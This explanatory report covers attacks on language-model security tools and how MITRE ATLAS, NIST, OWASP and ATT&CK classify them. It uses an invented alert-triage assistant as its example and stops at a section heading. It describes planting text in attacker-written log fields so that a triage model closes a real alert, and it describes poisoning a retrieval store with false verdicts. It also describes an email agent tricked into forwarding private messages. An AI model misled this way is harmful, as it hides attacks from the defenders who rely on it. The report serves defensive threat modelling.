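# Attacks on security tools built on language models, and how threat frameworks classify them

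## Security tools that use language models, and the attacker-written data they read

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM security tool is a product or script that uses an LLM to read security data and produce a verdict, summary, recommendation or action. Security teams collect far more data than their staff can read, so they use these tools to help.

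Attackers write some of the data that these tools read, which lets them attack the tools. They may plant text that gets the model to follow their instructions instead of its operator's (prompt injection), or craft a harmful file so that the tool classifies it as harmless (evasion). They may also tamper with the data the tool learns from (data poisoning), extract secrets through it (exfiltration) or overload it with work (denial of service). Some tools also have more powers than their task needs, which security researchers call excessive agency. An attacker who misleads such a tool can use those powers against the organisation that owns it.

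### What happens in a security operations centre

Most of these tools are used in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation for attacks and respond to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) divides a SOC's work into detection, analysis and response.

Detection starts from logs, the records that servers, firewalls and applications keep of events such as login attempts, web page requests and program launches. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers the logs in one place and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) does a similar job on individual laptops and servers. Either can raise an alert. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security staff surveyed said endpoint alerts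 trigger a response from their team, and 78% said automated SIEM alerts do.

Analysis begins with triage, which means deciding which alerts are harmless, which need investigation and which are urgent. Junior analysts do most of it and pass difficult cases to more senior staff. Most alerts turn out to be false alarms, and people who sort through them all day miss real attacks or get to them late. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) uses the usual name for this problem, alert fatigue.

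Response means containing the attack, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network or revoking somebody's login. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms carry out some of these steps automatically, following playbooks that staff write beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt services people need.

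Much of this older automation works only when somebody has foreseen the pattern. A language model can make some sense of a record that nobody wrote a rule for. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed a security tester who had to read a wireless controller's log in an unfamiliar format. The tester gave the model the device's documentation, then the log, and said this "helped a lot".

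### The kinds of tool

The tools differ in what they read, and so in how much of their input an outsider gets to write.

| Kind of tool | What it reads | What it produces | What an outsider may have written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and summary assistant | Alerts, log lines, past cases | A verdict, or a short account for an analyst | Usernames tried, web addresses requested |
| File and malware analyser | Suspect programs, scripts and documents | An explanation of what the file does, often with a verdict | The whole file |
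| Phishing filter | Emails with their links and attachments | A verdict on each message | The whole message |
| Code reviewer | Source code and proposed changes | A list of likely weaknesses, sometimes with repairs | Contributed code and its comments |
| Testing agent | Replies from the systems it probes | A list of weaknesses, and the next probe | Any content that outsiders left on those systems |
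| Automated responder | Alerts and other tools' findings | An action, such as isolating a machine | Text carried over from the alert |

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a triage assistant in use. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's SOC for about fourteen months and built the assistant around the routine they had learned there. They had noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of it deciding how to close cases.

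Their assistant is an agent, a language model that takes several steps and calls tools, such as searches or commands, to carry out a task. Given an alert, it looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services (databases of known hostile addresses and files). It then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with that address, traces the machine to a device and the device to a person, and drafts a report. Every tool it can call is read-only, and a human closes the case. Analysts reused its output in their closing report in more than 90% of cases, though that doesn't mean the output was correct. The read-only design stops a misled model from changing anything in the SOC's systems, but an analyst could still copy its wrong conclusion into the closing report.

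Evidence on the other kinds of tool is more uneven. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that the SOC had tried a home-built phishing filter on more than 300 emails its spam filters had missed, and was "pleasantly surprised" by it. A few interviewees had only ideas for malware analysis, such as having a model summarise what a suspect file did inside an isolated test machine. There is plenty of research on code review. Habibzadeh and colleagues catalogue many collections of flawed code, mostly in C, that researchers use to train and test models. Testing agents attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before attackers do.

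### Who uses them, and for what

In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, 79% used some form of AI or machine learning: 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. Use outside a defined workflow usually means that nobody has decided how to check the results. The figures include older machine learning, so at most 79% used language models, but the exact share is unknown.

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at language models specifically. Their paper, *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, presented at the SOUPS conference on usable security, analyses what practitioners wrote on Reddit. They searched nine cybersecurity forums, found relevant threads in three, and labelled 892 posts from December 2022 to September 2025. Two people labelled the same batches until they agreed closely on every label, then one of them labelled the rest.

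Of the 325 posts that described a use, 139 (43%) concerned triage and incident response, 88 concerned writing scripts and search queries, and 84 concerned reports and documentation. Among posts about uses that people had adopted, scripts and queries made up 28%, reporting 26%, and triage and response 18%. Practitioners appear to discuss using language models for triage much more than they do it. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a model with little or no human involvement. In one, a chief information security officer described a tool that automatically isolates machines, runs full scans and disables suspicious accounts.

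The share of posts about adoption that reported active use rose from 27% between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% over the following eleven months. The first figure is based on 7 of 26 posts, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though the later period includes 181 posts from people using the tools. The study counts posts, not organisations, and Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were. They also note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than practitioners in general.

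Studies using other methods found much the same. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC put to GPT-4 over ten months: 31% were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% about drafting or editing text. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, who named 15 uses for the models. Most valued them for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but most also rejected them for core decisions such as detection. One exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who had already deployed an application that automates part of incident response, including triage of "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly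 short time.

Research follows the same pattern as practice. Habibzadeh and colleagues sorted 138 papers by phase and found the most on detection and the fewest on response. Researchers have therefore least studied the tools that act, where a successful attack does the most direct damage.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic operation is to predict the next token. The text it receives is its prompt. To build a triage assistant, a developer writes instructions, adds the alert below them, and sends both as a single prompt. The model can use only the text of that prompt to determine where the instructions end and the alert begins.

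Older software had a similar problem and solved it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, December 2025), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the comparison with databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and in SQL injection an attacker types a command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. To prevent this, the program sends its own command and the surname separately, so that the database can never treat the surname as a command. Telephone networks had the same kind of problem even earlier. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch, until a new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*).

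A language model has no second channel of this kind. Developers can reduce the risk by putting tags around the alert or training the model to give the operator's instructions priority. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, and that prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can persuade it to misuse. Even if the prediction is wrong, the advice applies to tools built now, because no complete fix exists yet.

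All this applies to any program that feeds outside text to a language model, but security tools routinely read text written by attackers. Somebody who wants to mislead a shopping assistant has to get text onto a page that the assistant will later read. Somebody attacking a web server can skip that step, because the server logs the attack, including the parts the attacker chose. An attacker-written field is a part of a log, file, message or alert whose text an outsider can choose. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists examples such as the web address requested, the user agent (a line identifying the browser or app), the domain name looked up and the username tried. The attacker doesn't need to break in first, because even a failed login leaves its username in the log. In the paper's tests on one small model, some kinds of planted text changed the output often and others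 hardly ever.

The SOC cannot discard these fields either. An odd web address is often the best evidence of an attack, and a filter that removed everything hostile would remove what the analysts are looking for. Practitioners know about the danger. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list of risks they put to their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising both.

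### Some basic security terms

Security practitioners classify harm by which of three properties it violates, and OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people entitled to use it can do so reliably and on time. A triage assistant can violate each of these by revealing the contents of private logs, returning a verdict that an attacker has manipulated, or falling so far behind that nobody sees an urgent alert until the next day.

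A trust boundary is a point where data passes from an untrusted party into a component that acts on it. In an LLM security tool, the boundary belongs between the SIEM and the prompt, rather than at the network edge or login page, where designers of ordinary software often draw it. The same organisation owns both sides of this boundary, but the SIEM stores usernames and web addresses written by outsiders.

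A threat model is a written account of what is protected, who may attack it, by which routes, and what the defenders do about each. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends starting from a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's main components, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The defenders then mark trust boundaries on the diagram and ask, for each arrow that crosses one, what happens if the data is hostile.

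### The example tool

The example tool is an invented alert-triage assistant. Nobody sells it, and its numbers are round ones that make the arithmetic easy.

The tool handles 10,000 alerts a day and uses 4,000 tokens on each, including the instructions, the alert, the past cases and the answer. That is 40 million tokens a day out of a capacity of 60 million, so it can handle 5,000 more alerts a day before a backlog forms.

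For each alert, the tool fetches the 5 most similar past cases from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents or past cases that supplies passages for the language model's prompt. The tool closes alerts it labels harmless, sends doubtful ones to an analyst, and can act on urgent ones immediately by isolating a machine or disabling an account. It stores each of its own verdicts as a new case. Analysts recheck 2% of closed cases, which would be 200 a day if the tool closed every alert. A small, separate scoring model rates how likely each new alert is to be a real attack. This score sets the alert's place in the queue and is included in the language model's prompt. The SOC retrains the scoring model every month on the verdicts of closed cases.

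Most of these features exist in real tools, though seldom all in one tool. The security officer on Reddit described the power to isolate machines and disable accounts. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, one of whom proposed triaging alerts by comparing them with past ones, but none reported having such a system. The university assistant that Banstola and colleagues built has a much more cautious design, since it cannot change anything and closes nothing.

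Suppose the SIEM raises an alert at 9:14 a.m. for thirty failed logins to one employee's webmail account in five minutes. The alert includes the time, the source address, the username tried, the user agent and the account's recent history, which shows a password change at 8:50. The scoring model gives the alert a low score, and it waits in the queue. The tool then retrieves five past cases. In four of them, a phone had kept trying an old password after its owner changed it, and in the fifth, someone was guessing passwords. The tool sends the language model instructions, the alert, the score and the cases in one prompt. The model returns the verdict "harmless", with a sentence about the password change. The tool closes the alert, and there is a 98% chance that no analyst will look at it again. The tool also stores the verdict, which it may retrieve as a past case for a later alert and which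 will count as a correct answer when the scoring model is next retrained.

In this case the verdict was right, and the phone had caused the alert. If an attacker had been guessing passwords that morning, the SIEM would have produced an alert with the same fields, and the attacker would have chosen the text in two of them, the username and the user agent.

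## How MITRE ATLAS organises attacks on AI systems

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains the public catalogues ATT&CK and ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computers and networks, and ATLAS covers attacks on systems that use AI, in the same format. Both are relevant when an attacker tries to guess the password to a webmail account and also misleads the AI tool that triages the resulting alerts.

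In that format, a tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an operation, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific versions. A mitigation is a defence against particular techniques. In a case study, MITRE breaks one real attack or demonstration into steps and matches them to techniques.

Every entry has a number. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, where AML stands for adversarial machine learning, and injection through data that the model reads is AML.T0051.001. A vendor and a customer can use the numbers to check that they mean the same attack. Many ATLAS entries link to their ATT&CK counterparts, which helps teams that already label their alerts with ATT&CK numbers. MITRE built the ATLAS Navigator, a web app for browsing and annotating the catalogue, from a copy of the ATT&CK Navigator.

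### Growth since 2020

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, dates the collection to 23 October 2020. It began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and many of its oldest entries concern fooling a model with altered inputs, copying it, or tampering with its training data. MITRE added prompt injection in October 2023, about eleven months after ChatGPT came out. It added attacks on retrieval stores in March 2025 and a large group of attacks on agents in September 2025.

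The ATLAS website opened in June 2021. The first two rows below use MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021) and *Updates* (2025). The third row uses a count from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (v2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not listed | 13 |
| September 2025 (v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
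| Early 2026 (v5.4.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

ATLAS had 101 techniques by May 2026, according to *mitre atlas*, a third-party index of that month's release. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics and at least 68 sub-techniques. ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK, whose catalogue for company networks had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

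These counts are a poor measure of how fast new attacks appear, because MITRE also divides old entries into narrower ones. In March 2026, for instance, it added three sub-techniques to Cost Harvesting, a 2021 entry about running up a victim's bills.

The number of tactics has hardly changed, but MITRE has rewritten most of them. In 2021 it took 14 of the 16 directly from ATT&CK. The dates in the current file suggest that in January 2022 it kept ten of those, redefining them for AI systems, and that it brought back the other four between October 2023 and October 2025. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which have no counterpart in ATT&CK, date from May 2021.

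Companies now do much of the work of expanding ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project called Secure AI, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 so that its members could contribute. They thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet, and several banks. The project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which MITRE now names by year and month. These contributors have the advantage of seeing attacks at first hand, but ATLAS will probably be best on attacks that companies notice and are willing to report.

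### The example tool, tactic by tactic

MITRE arranges the tactics roughly in the order of an operation, from research to damage. For each tactic, the table lists what an attacker targeting the example tool would want, though some of these aims would be hard to achieve.

| Tactic | What an attacker on the example tool would want |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | To learn that the SOC triages alerts with a language model |
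| Resource Development | To obtain accounts, computers and software for the attack |
| Initial Access | To get text into an alert, for which a failed login is enough |
| AI Model Access | To have the model process that text, and ideally to see how it responds |
| Execution | To run malicious code on the server that hosts the tool |
| Persistence | To leave something behind that lasts, such as a false verdict among the past cases |
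| Privilege Escalation | To gain powers that the tool has and the attacker lacks, such as disabling accounts |
| Defense Evasion | To have the tool close a real alert as harmless |
| Credential Access | To find passwords or keys in the logs or in the tool's settings |
| Discovery | To work out which data and actions the tool can reach |
| Lateral Movement | To get from the tool into the SIEM or another connected system |
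| Collection | To gather alerts, past cases and details of internal machines |
| AI Attack Staging | To tailor inputs to this model, or false examples to the scoring model |
| Command and Control | To keep sending orders to a compromised tool without being noticed |
| Exfiltration | To get the SOC's private data out |
| Impact | To overload the tool, isolate machines the business needs, or make analysts stop trusting it |

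Few attackers would need all sixteen tactics. When someone guesses passwords, the failed logins give them both initial access and a limited form of model access, because MITRE includes indirect access through a product that uses AI. After that, the attacker only needs the security tool to classify the logins as harmless.

That verdict comes under Defense Evasion, a tactic that dates from January 2022 and that MITRE defines as trying to avoid detection "by AI-enabled security software", such as malware detectors. Three months earlier, MITRE had added the case study *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021). ATLAS therefore covered attacks on AI security tools well before SOCs had tools built on language models.

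The definition treats the security tool as an obstacle to the attacker, but an attacker could also use the example tool. Getting it to disable the finance director's account would serve Privilege Escalation and Impact, and getting it to reveal the contents of a log would serve Exfiltration. A team that looked only under the one tactic defined in terms of security software would miss both attacks.

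### Predictive, generative, agentic or enterprise

In the July 2026 data, each technique has one or more platform labels showing which kinds of system it applies to. Predictive AI covers models that classify or score things, generative AI covers models that produce text, images or other content, and agentic AI covers agents. Enterprise covers the ordinary computers, accounts and people around the model. Training Data Poisoning has all three AI labels, while Phishing has only Enterprise.

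All four apply to the example tool. Its scoring model is predictive, and its language model is generative. It counts as agentic because it can isolate machines and disable accounts. It also runs on servers with passwords, administrators and software updates, like the SOC's other systems.

Filtering the catalogue by these labels can hide relevant techniques. MITRE labels Evade AI Model, which covers slipping past a malware detector, as predictive only. It gives the same label to Craft Adversarial Data, which covers preparing misleading inputs, and to its five sub-techniques. All of these date from 2021, when the detectors were classifiers. A team that thinks of its triage assistant as generative AI and filters by that label would miss all seven. But an assistant that reads an alert and returns "harmless" is classifying, whatever kind of model it uses, and an attacker can try to make it answer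 wrongly in much the same way. It is safer to choose labels by what the tool does as well as how it works.

### What the maturity labels measure

MITRE introduced another label, maturity, in September 2025 to describe the kind of evidence behind a technique. It has three levels. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked on a realistic AI system in a demonstration or a red team exercise, where friendly experts play the attackers. It is realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident targeting an AI system.

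In the July 2026 data, 57 of the 142 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0089 are marked realized, 70 demonstrated and 15 feasible. The best evidence on record for about half of them is therefore a demonstration.

The levels don't measure how dangerous a technique is. A single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", and further incidents don't change the label, so it doesn't show how often the technique is used. The levels don't measure severity either. MITRE marks Consumer Hardware, which means buying ordinary equipment for an attack, as realized, and attacks through the hardware supply chain as only feasible, though a compromised chip supplier could do far more harm. The labels also give no success rate, and they apply to a technique in general, so an incident involving a customer-service chatbot can make a technique realized even if nobody has tried it on a SOC.

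The label also depends on how specific the entry is. Prompt injection as a whole is labelled "realized", and so is direct injection, in which the attacker types into the model's own interface. Indirect injection, through data that the model reads, is labelled only "demonstrated". An outside attacker would have to use the indirect kind against the example tool, because they have no access to its interface. A SOC manager who looked up only the general entry would therefore think the evidence for the relevant attack was stronger than MITRE's label for it indicates.

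Elsewhere, a label makes the evidence look weaker than it is. MITRE marks Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (impersonating people with AI-generated voices or video) as feasible, even though the same entry lists many reported real-world cases, including one said to have cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because a technique counts as realized only if the incident targeted an AI system, and these frauds targeted people.

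The ATLAS website has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. That seems reasonable for deciding what to read first, but maturity is a poor basis for leaving techniques out. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data, which means wasting analysts' time with junk data that triggers false detections, is rated only "feasible". But producing failed logins takes very little skill, and the example tool has room for 5,000 more alerts a day.

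### How an incident becomes an entry

ATLAS has turned quickly towards agents. In its September 2025 release, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, all concerned with agents or with the data and memory that language models draw on. They cover tampering with an agent's memory, changing its settings, stealing credentials stored in those settings, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed the 2023 entry LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

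MITRE developed these entries with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity also contributed to the first release of 2026, which added techniques for harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, planting data where an agent will find it, luring agents that browse the web, and destroying data through an agent. Zenity has a commercial interest in people worrying about agents, which is a reason to check the evidence behind each entry but not to dismiss the entries. The case studies make that evidence easier to check.

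One of Zenity's contributions to ATLAS concerns SesameOp, malware whose operators sent it commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of AI. ATLAS includes it as case study AML.CS0042. No existing technique quite described what the operators had done, and according to Zenity the case inspired a new one, AI Service API. As a result, ATLAS now includes some attacks carried out with AI as well as attacks on it.

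A single MITRE investigation covered several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without constant human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) outlines the investigation. The team matched what happened in each incident to ATLAS tactics and techniques, then drew the attack as a sequence of steps. From this they identified "chokepoint techniques", the ones attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks at once.

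The reference page *MITRE ATLAS* credits the investigation with seven new techniques and a case study of exposed OpenClaw control panels. That count is less certain than MITRE's own, because the page warns that some of its other ATLAS figures come from a vendor. Cunningham and Dotter present rapid reports as a model for future incidents because such reports get guidance to defenders sooner.

OpenClaw is not a security tool, so its chokepoints may differ from the example tool's. As far as we know, the example tool has no control panel open to the internet. MITRE's concern still applies, though, because the example tool acts on urgent alerts before a person has looked at them.

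### Criticisms of coverage

The July 2026 ATLAS data includes tactics for both Command and Control, which MITRE created in April 2024, and Lateral Movement, which it created on 27 October 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates the release that brought the total to 16 tactics to November 2025. A March 2026 criticism that ATLAS lacks both tactics was therefore wrong, though it would have been right about Lateral Movement in September 2025, when ATLAS had 15 tactics.

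Before September 2025, ATLAS covered little about threats to agents beyond the misuse of a model's plugins, which MITRE had included two years earlier. Zenity described the threats to agents as previously "poorly defined, if not entirely invisible", which is a little harsh for that period and no longer true. In the July 2026 data, 15 of the entries numbered up to AML.T0090 apply only to agents, and many more apply to agents and other systems.

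None of the four platform labels is specific to security tools, which is a more lasting limitation for a SOC. The relevant entries are spread across the tactics, so the team has to select them based on what its own tool reads and can do. Two teams with similar tools could reasonably select different entries.

ATLAS has monthly releases, so a statement about what it lacks can go out of date within weeks, and a threat model that cites it should name the release. The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK is also changing. In October 2026, MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to ATT&CK (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so an attack missing from one catalogue may now be in the other.

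## What NIST, OWASP and ATT&CK sort by, and why one attack gets several labels

An attack that has an ATLAS number usually fits into other schemes too, and the labels often seem to disagree. Besides MITRE's schemes, security teams commonly use one from NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) and one from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance). Most of the apparent disagreement arises because each scheme sorts by something different.

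### NIST: the attacker's goal and means

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. The March 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. It classifies attacks along five dimensions:

- the type of AI system, predictive or generative
- the stage at which the attack happens, training or deployment
- the attacker's goal
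- what the attacker can control or access
- what the attacker knows about the system

Attackers' main goals are to violate availability, integrity or privacy, the field's usual word for confidentiality. For generative systems there is a fourth, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model.

Suppose an attacker who is guessing passwords for a webmail account types text into the username field, and the text leads the example tool to close the resulting alert. In NIST's terms, this is an attack on a generative system at deployment. The attacker wants a wrong verdict, so the goal is an integrity violation. The attacker's only capability is "resource control", the ability to alter material that the model will read while it runs. The attacker cannot query the model, retrain it or change its parameters, and knows almost nothing about it, which makes this a black-box attack.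 NIST calls this combination indirect prompt injection and numbers it NISTAML.015.

That number appears three times in the taxonomy's index, under availability, integrity and privacy, because planted text can slow a tool down, make its output wrong or make it leak private information. A report that gives only the number leaves out which of these the attacker achieved. The index also omits two numbers used in the body of the document (NISTAML.016 and .017), so it needs checking against the body. In June 2025 NIST added a notice to the web page for the taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) about an error on the document page where the index begins.

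Three of the six attack classes in this report don't fit neatly into NIST's scheme. Its index lists evasion only under predictive AI, although Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment. The owners of a triage assistant should therefore read the predictive half of the taxonomy too, as with ATLAS's platform labels.

Tampering with training data counts as data poisoning, but planting a document in a retrieval store counts as a kind of indirect prompt injection. A single false verdict in the example tool could fit both categories, since the tool may retrieve it as a past case the same afternoon and the SOC will use it to retrain the scoring model at the end of the month.

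NIST's taxonomy has no class for excessive agency. Vassilev and colleagues leave out design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and their short section on agents treats dangerous powers as making the other attacks worse. This is a sensible limit for a taxonomy of attacks, but a SOC that used only NIST's list could overlook that its tool can disable any account in the company.

### OWASP: which risks matter most

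OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026, replacing the 2025 one. SC Media gives the ten risks in order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (using up computing power or money)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (revealing instructions or other text that users should not see)
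9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search technology behind retrieval stores)
10. Improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software without checking it)

According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by Mend.io, which sells AI security products, practitioners' votes made up 75% of the weight in the ranking. The other 25% came from 6,639 real incidents, and this was the first edition to use such data. The two sources agreed about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, but misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data.

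They disagreed about prompt injection as well. It ranked first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. According to the security company Invicti, the list's explanation is a "defense effect", meaning that the count is low because organisations already defend against it. That may be right, but another possible reason is that incident databases tend to record what went wrong, and the victim may never learn how it happened. If a chatbot gives away customer records, the database will probably list it as "disclosure" even if planted text caused it.

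The ten entries in OWASP's list are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, excessive agency is a fault in a tool's design, and disclosure is a result. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, because models make mistakes. This mixture doesn't matter much for OWASP's purpose, which is to help developers decide what to work on first, but it means one event can belong under several entries.

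One of OWASP's own examples fits three of its categories. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, describes an email assistant that only needs to read messages but uses a plugin that can also send them. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP lists this under excessive agency, but it could equally be listed under prompt injection, the attacker's method, or sensitive information disclosure, the result.

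OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose current edition is also labelled 2026. According to Mend.io, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The example tool isolates machines and stores its own verdicts for later use, so its owners need both lists.

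The agentic list begins with goal hijack, in which attackers manipulate an agent's "stated or inferred goals", in Lasso Security's words. It also includes tool misuse, and Auth0 summarises several other entries. Memory and context poisoning is planting bad data in what an agent remembers so that it later makes unsafe decisions. Cascading failures are single faults that spread and grow across a network of agents. Human-agent trust exploitation is using an agent's persuasiveness to get a person to do something unsafe. That last risk applies even to a read-only assistant such as the one Banstola and colleagues built.

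Some of these entries make more sense as stages of one attack than as alternatives. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a sequence in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and then to people trusting the agent too much. An analyst who has to choose a single entry for such an attack will probably pick the one for the stage the SOC noticed.

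OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) helps readers translate between schemes. It connects 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and several from outside security. It should save a compliance team a lot of work, but it can't match every entry one to one, because a design fault in one scheme may have no counterpart in a scheme that lists attackers' actions.

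### ATT&CK: what attackers have done

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so it catalogues what attackers have done. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) adds that MITRE classifies by behaviour, not by the attacker's software. A phishing email written by a language model is therefore still classified as phishing.

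This principle excludes excessive agency, which is a choice the defender made. It also makes ATT&CK slower than ATLAS to add attacks that only researchers have carried out.

ATT&CK has nevertheless started to cover AI directly. In version 20, released in October 2026, MITRE added AI techniques and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The new AI techniques are probably few, since the whole catalogue for company networks grew by only five techniques and four sub-techniques between April and October, to 227 and 479, and some of those may be unrelated to AI. ATLAS is still the fuller source on attacks against AI systems.

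### Stealth or Defense Impairment

In version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Going by the names, disguising malware as an ordinary system file would be Stealth, and switching off endpoint security software would be Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July 2026, so a team converting that label to ATT&CK has to choose between the two new tactics.

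Deceiving a triage tool doesn't fit neatly into either category. The argument for Stealth is that the defence still works. The tool keeps running, its settings are unchanged, and it will judge the next alert as well as before. The deception has only hidden one attacker's activity.

On the other hand, the SIEM recorded the failed logins and raised an alert, so the attacker stopped the tool from assessing the evidence rather than hiding it. This argument for Defense Impairment is stronger for prompt injection, where the model follows the attacker's instructions, than for evasion, where the model assesses the evidence but gets it wrong.

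A workable test is whether the tool would still judge other alerts correctly after the attack. If it would, Stealth is the better label. If it wouldn't, for example because the attacker has corrupted the scoring model's training data or flooded the tool with junk alerts, the label should be Defense Impairment. In both cases the SOC has to find out what else the attacker did undetected, but after an impairment it also has to repair the tool and recheck the verdicts the tool has given since.

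By this test, getting the example tool to close one alert is Stealth at first. But the tool stores every verdict as a past case. If it wrongly closes an alert at 9:14, it may retrieve that verdict as one of the five cases for a similar alert at 9:40, which may make it more likely to get that one wrong too. The attacker has then also impaired the defence without doing anything further, so the SOC should record both tactics.

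### The six classes in each scheme

The table places the six classes in each scheme. The ATT&CK column gives tactics because each class is broad enough to involve many techniques. "Gap" means the scheme has no category for the class itself, though a related one may cover part of it.

| Class | NIST (2025) | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP agentic list (2026) | ATT&CK tactic (v20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
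| Prompt injection | Direct (NISTAML.018) or indirect (.015) | Prompt injection (1st) | Agent goal hijack | Gap: the tactic depends on the attacker's aim |
| Evasion | Evasion (.022), for predictive AI. Gap for generative AI | Gap: misinformation (7th) covers wrong answers in general | Gap | Stealth |
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning (.013) for training data, indirect prompt injection (.015) for retrieval stores | Data and model poisoning (5th), vector and embedding weaknesses (9th) | Memory and context poisoning | Gap: Defense Impairment if it degrades a security tool |
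| Exfiltration | Privacy compromise (.03) | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd), hidden context exposure (8th) | Gap: a possible result of goal hijack or tool misuse | Exfiltration |
| Denial of service | Availability breakdown (.01) | Unbounded consumption (6th) | Gap: cascading failures if the fault spreads | Impact |
| Excessive agency | Gap | Excessive agency (3rd) | Gap: tool misuse covers one way to exploit it | Gap: Privilege Escalation if an attacker borrows the tool's powers |

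The evasion row should worry a SOC most. Evasion means getting a detector to pass something harmful. It is among the oldest attacks on security software, yet neither OWASP list has an entry for it and NIST lists it only under predictive AI. Someone who used only the OWASP lists to write a threat model for a language-model malware analyser could leave out the attack that malware authors are most likely to try.

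Stored attacks, by contrast, fit too many categories. Invicti notes that an injection written to an agent's memory or a retrieval store affects every later session that reads it, and treats this as part of OWASP's prompt injection entry. The same stored document could also count as data poisoning or an embedding weakness.

### One event with several labels

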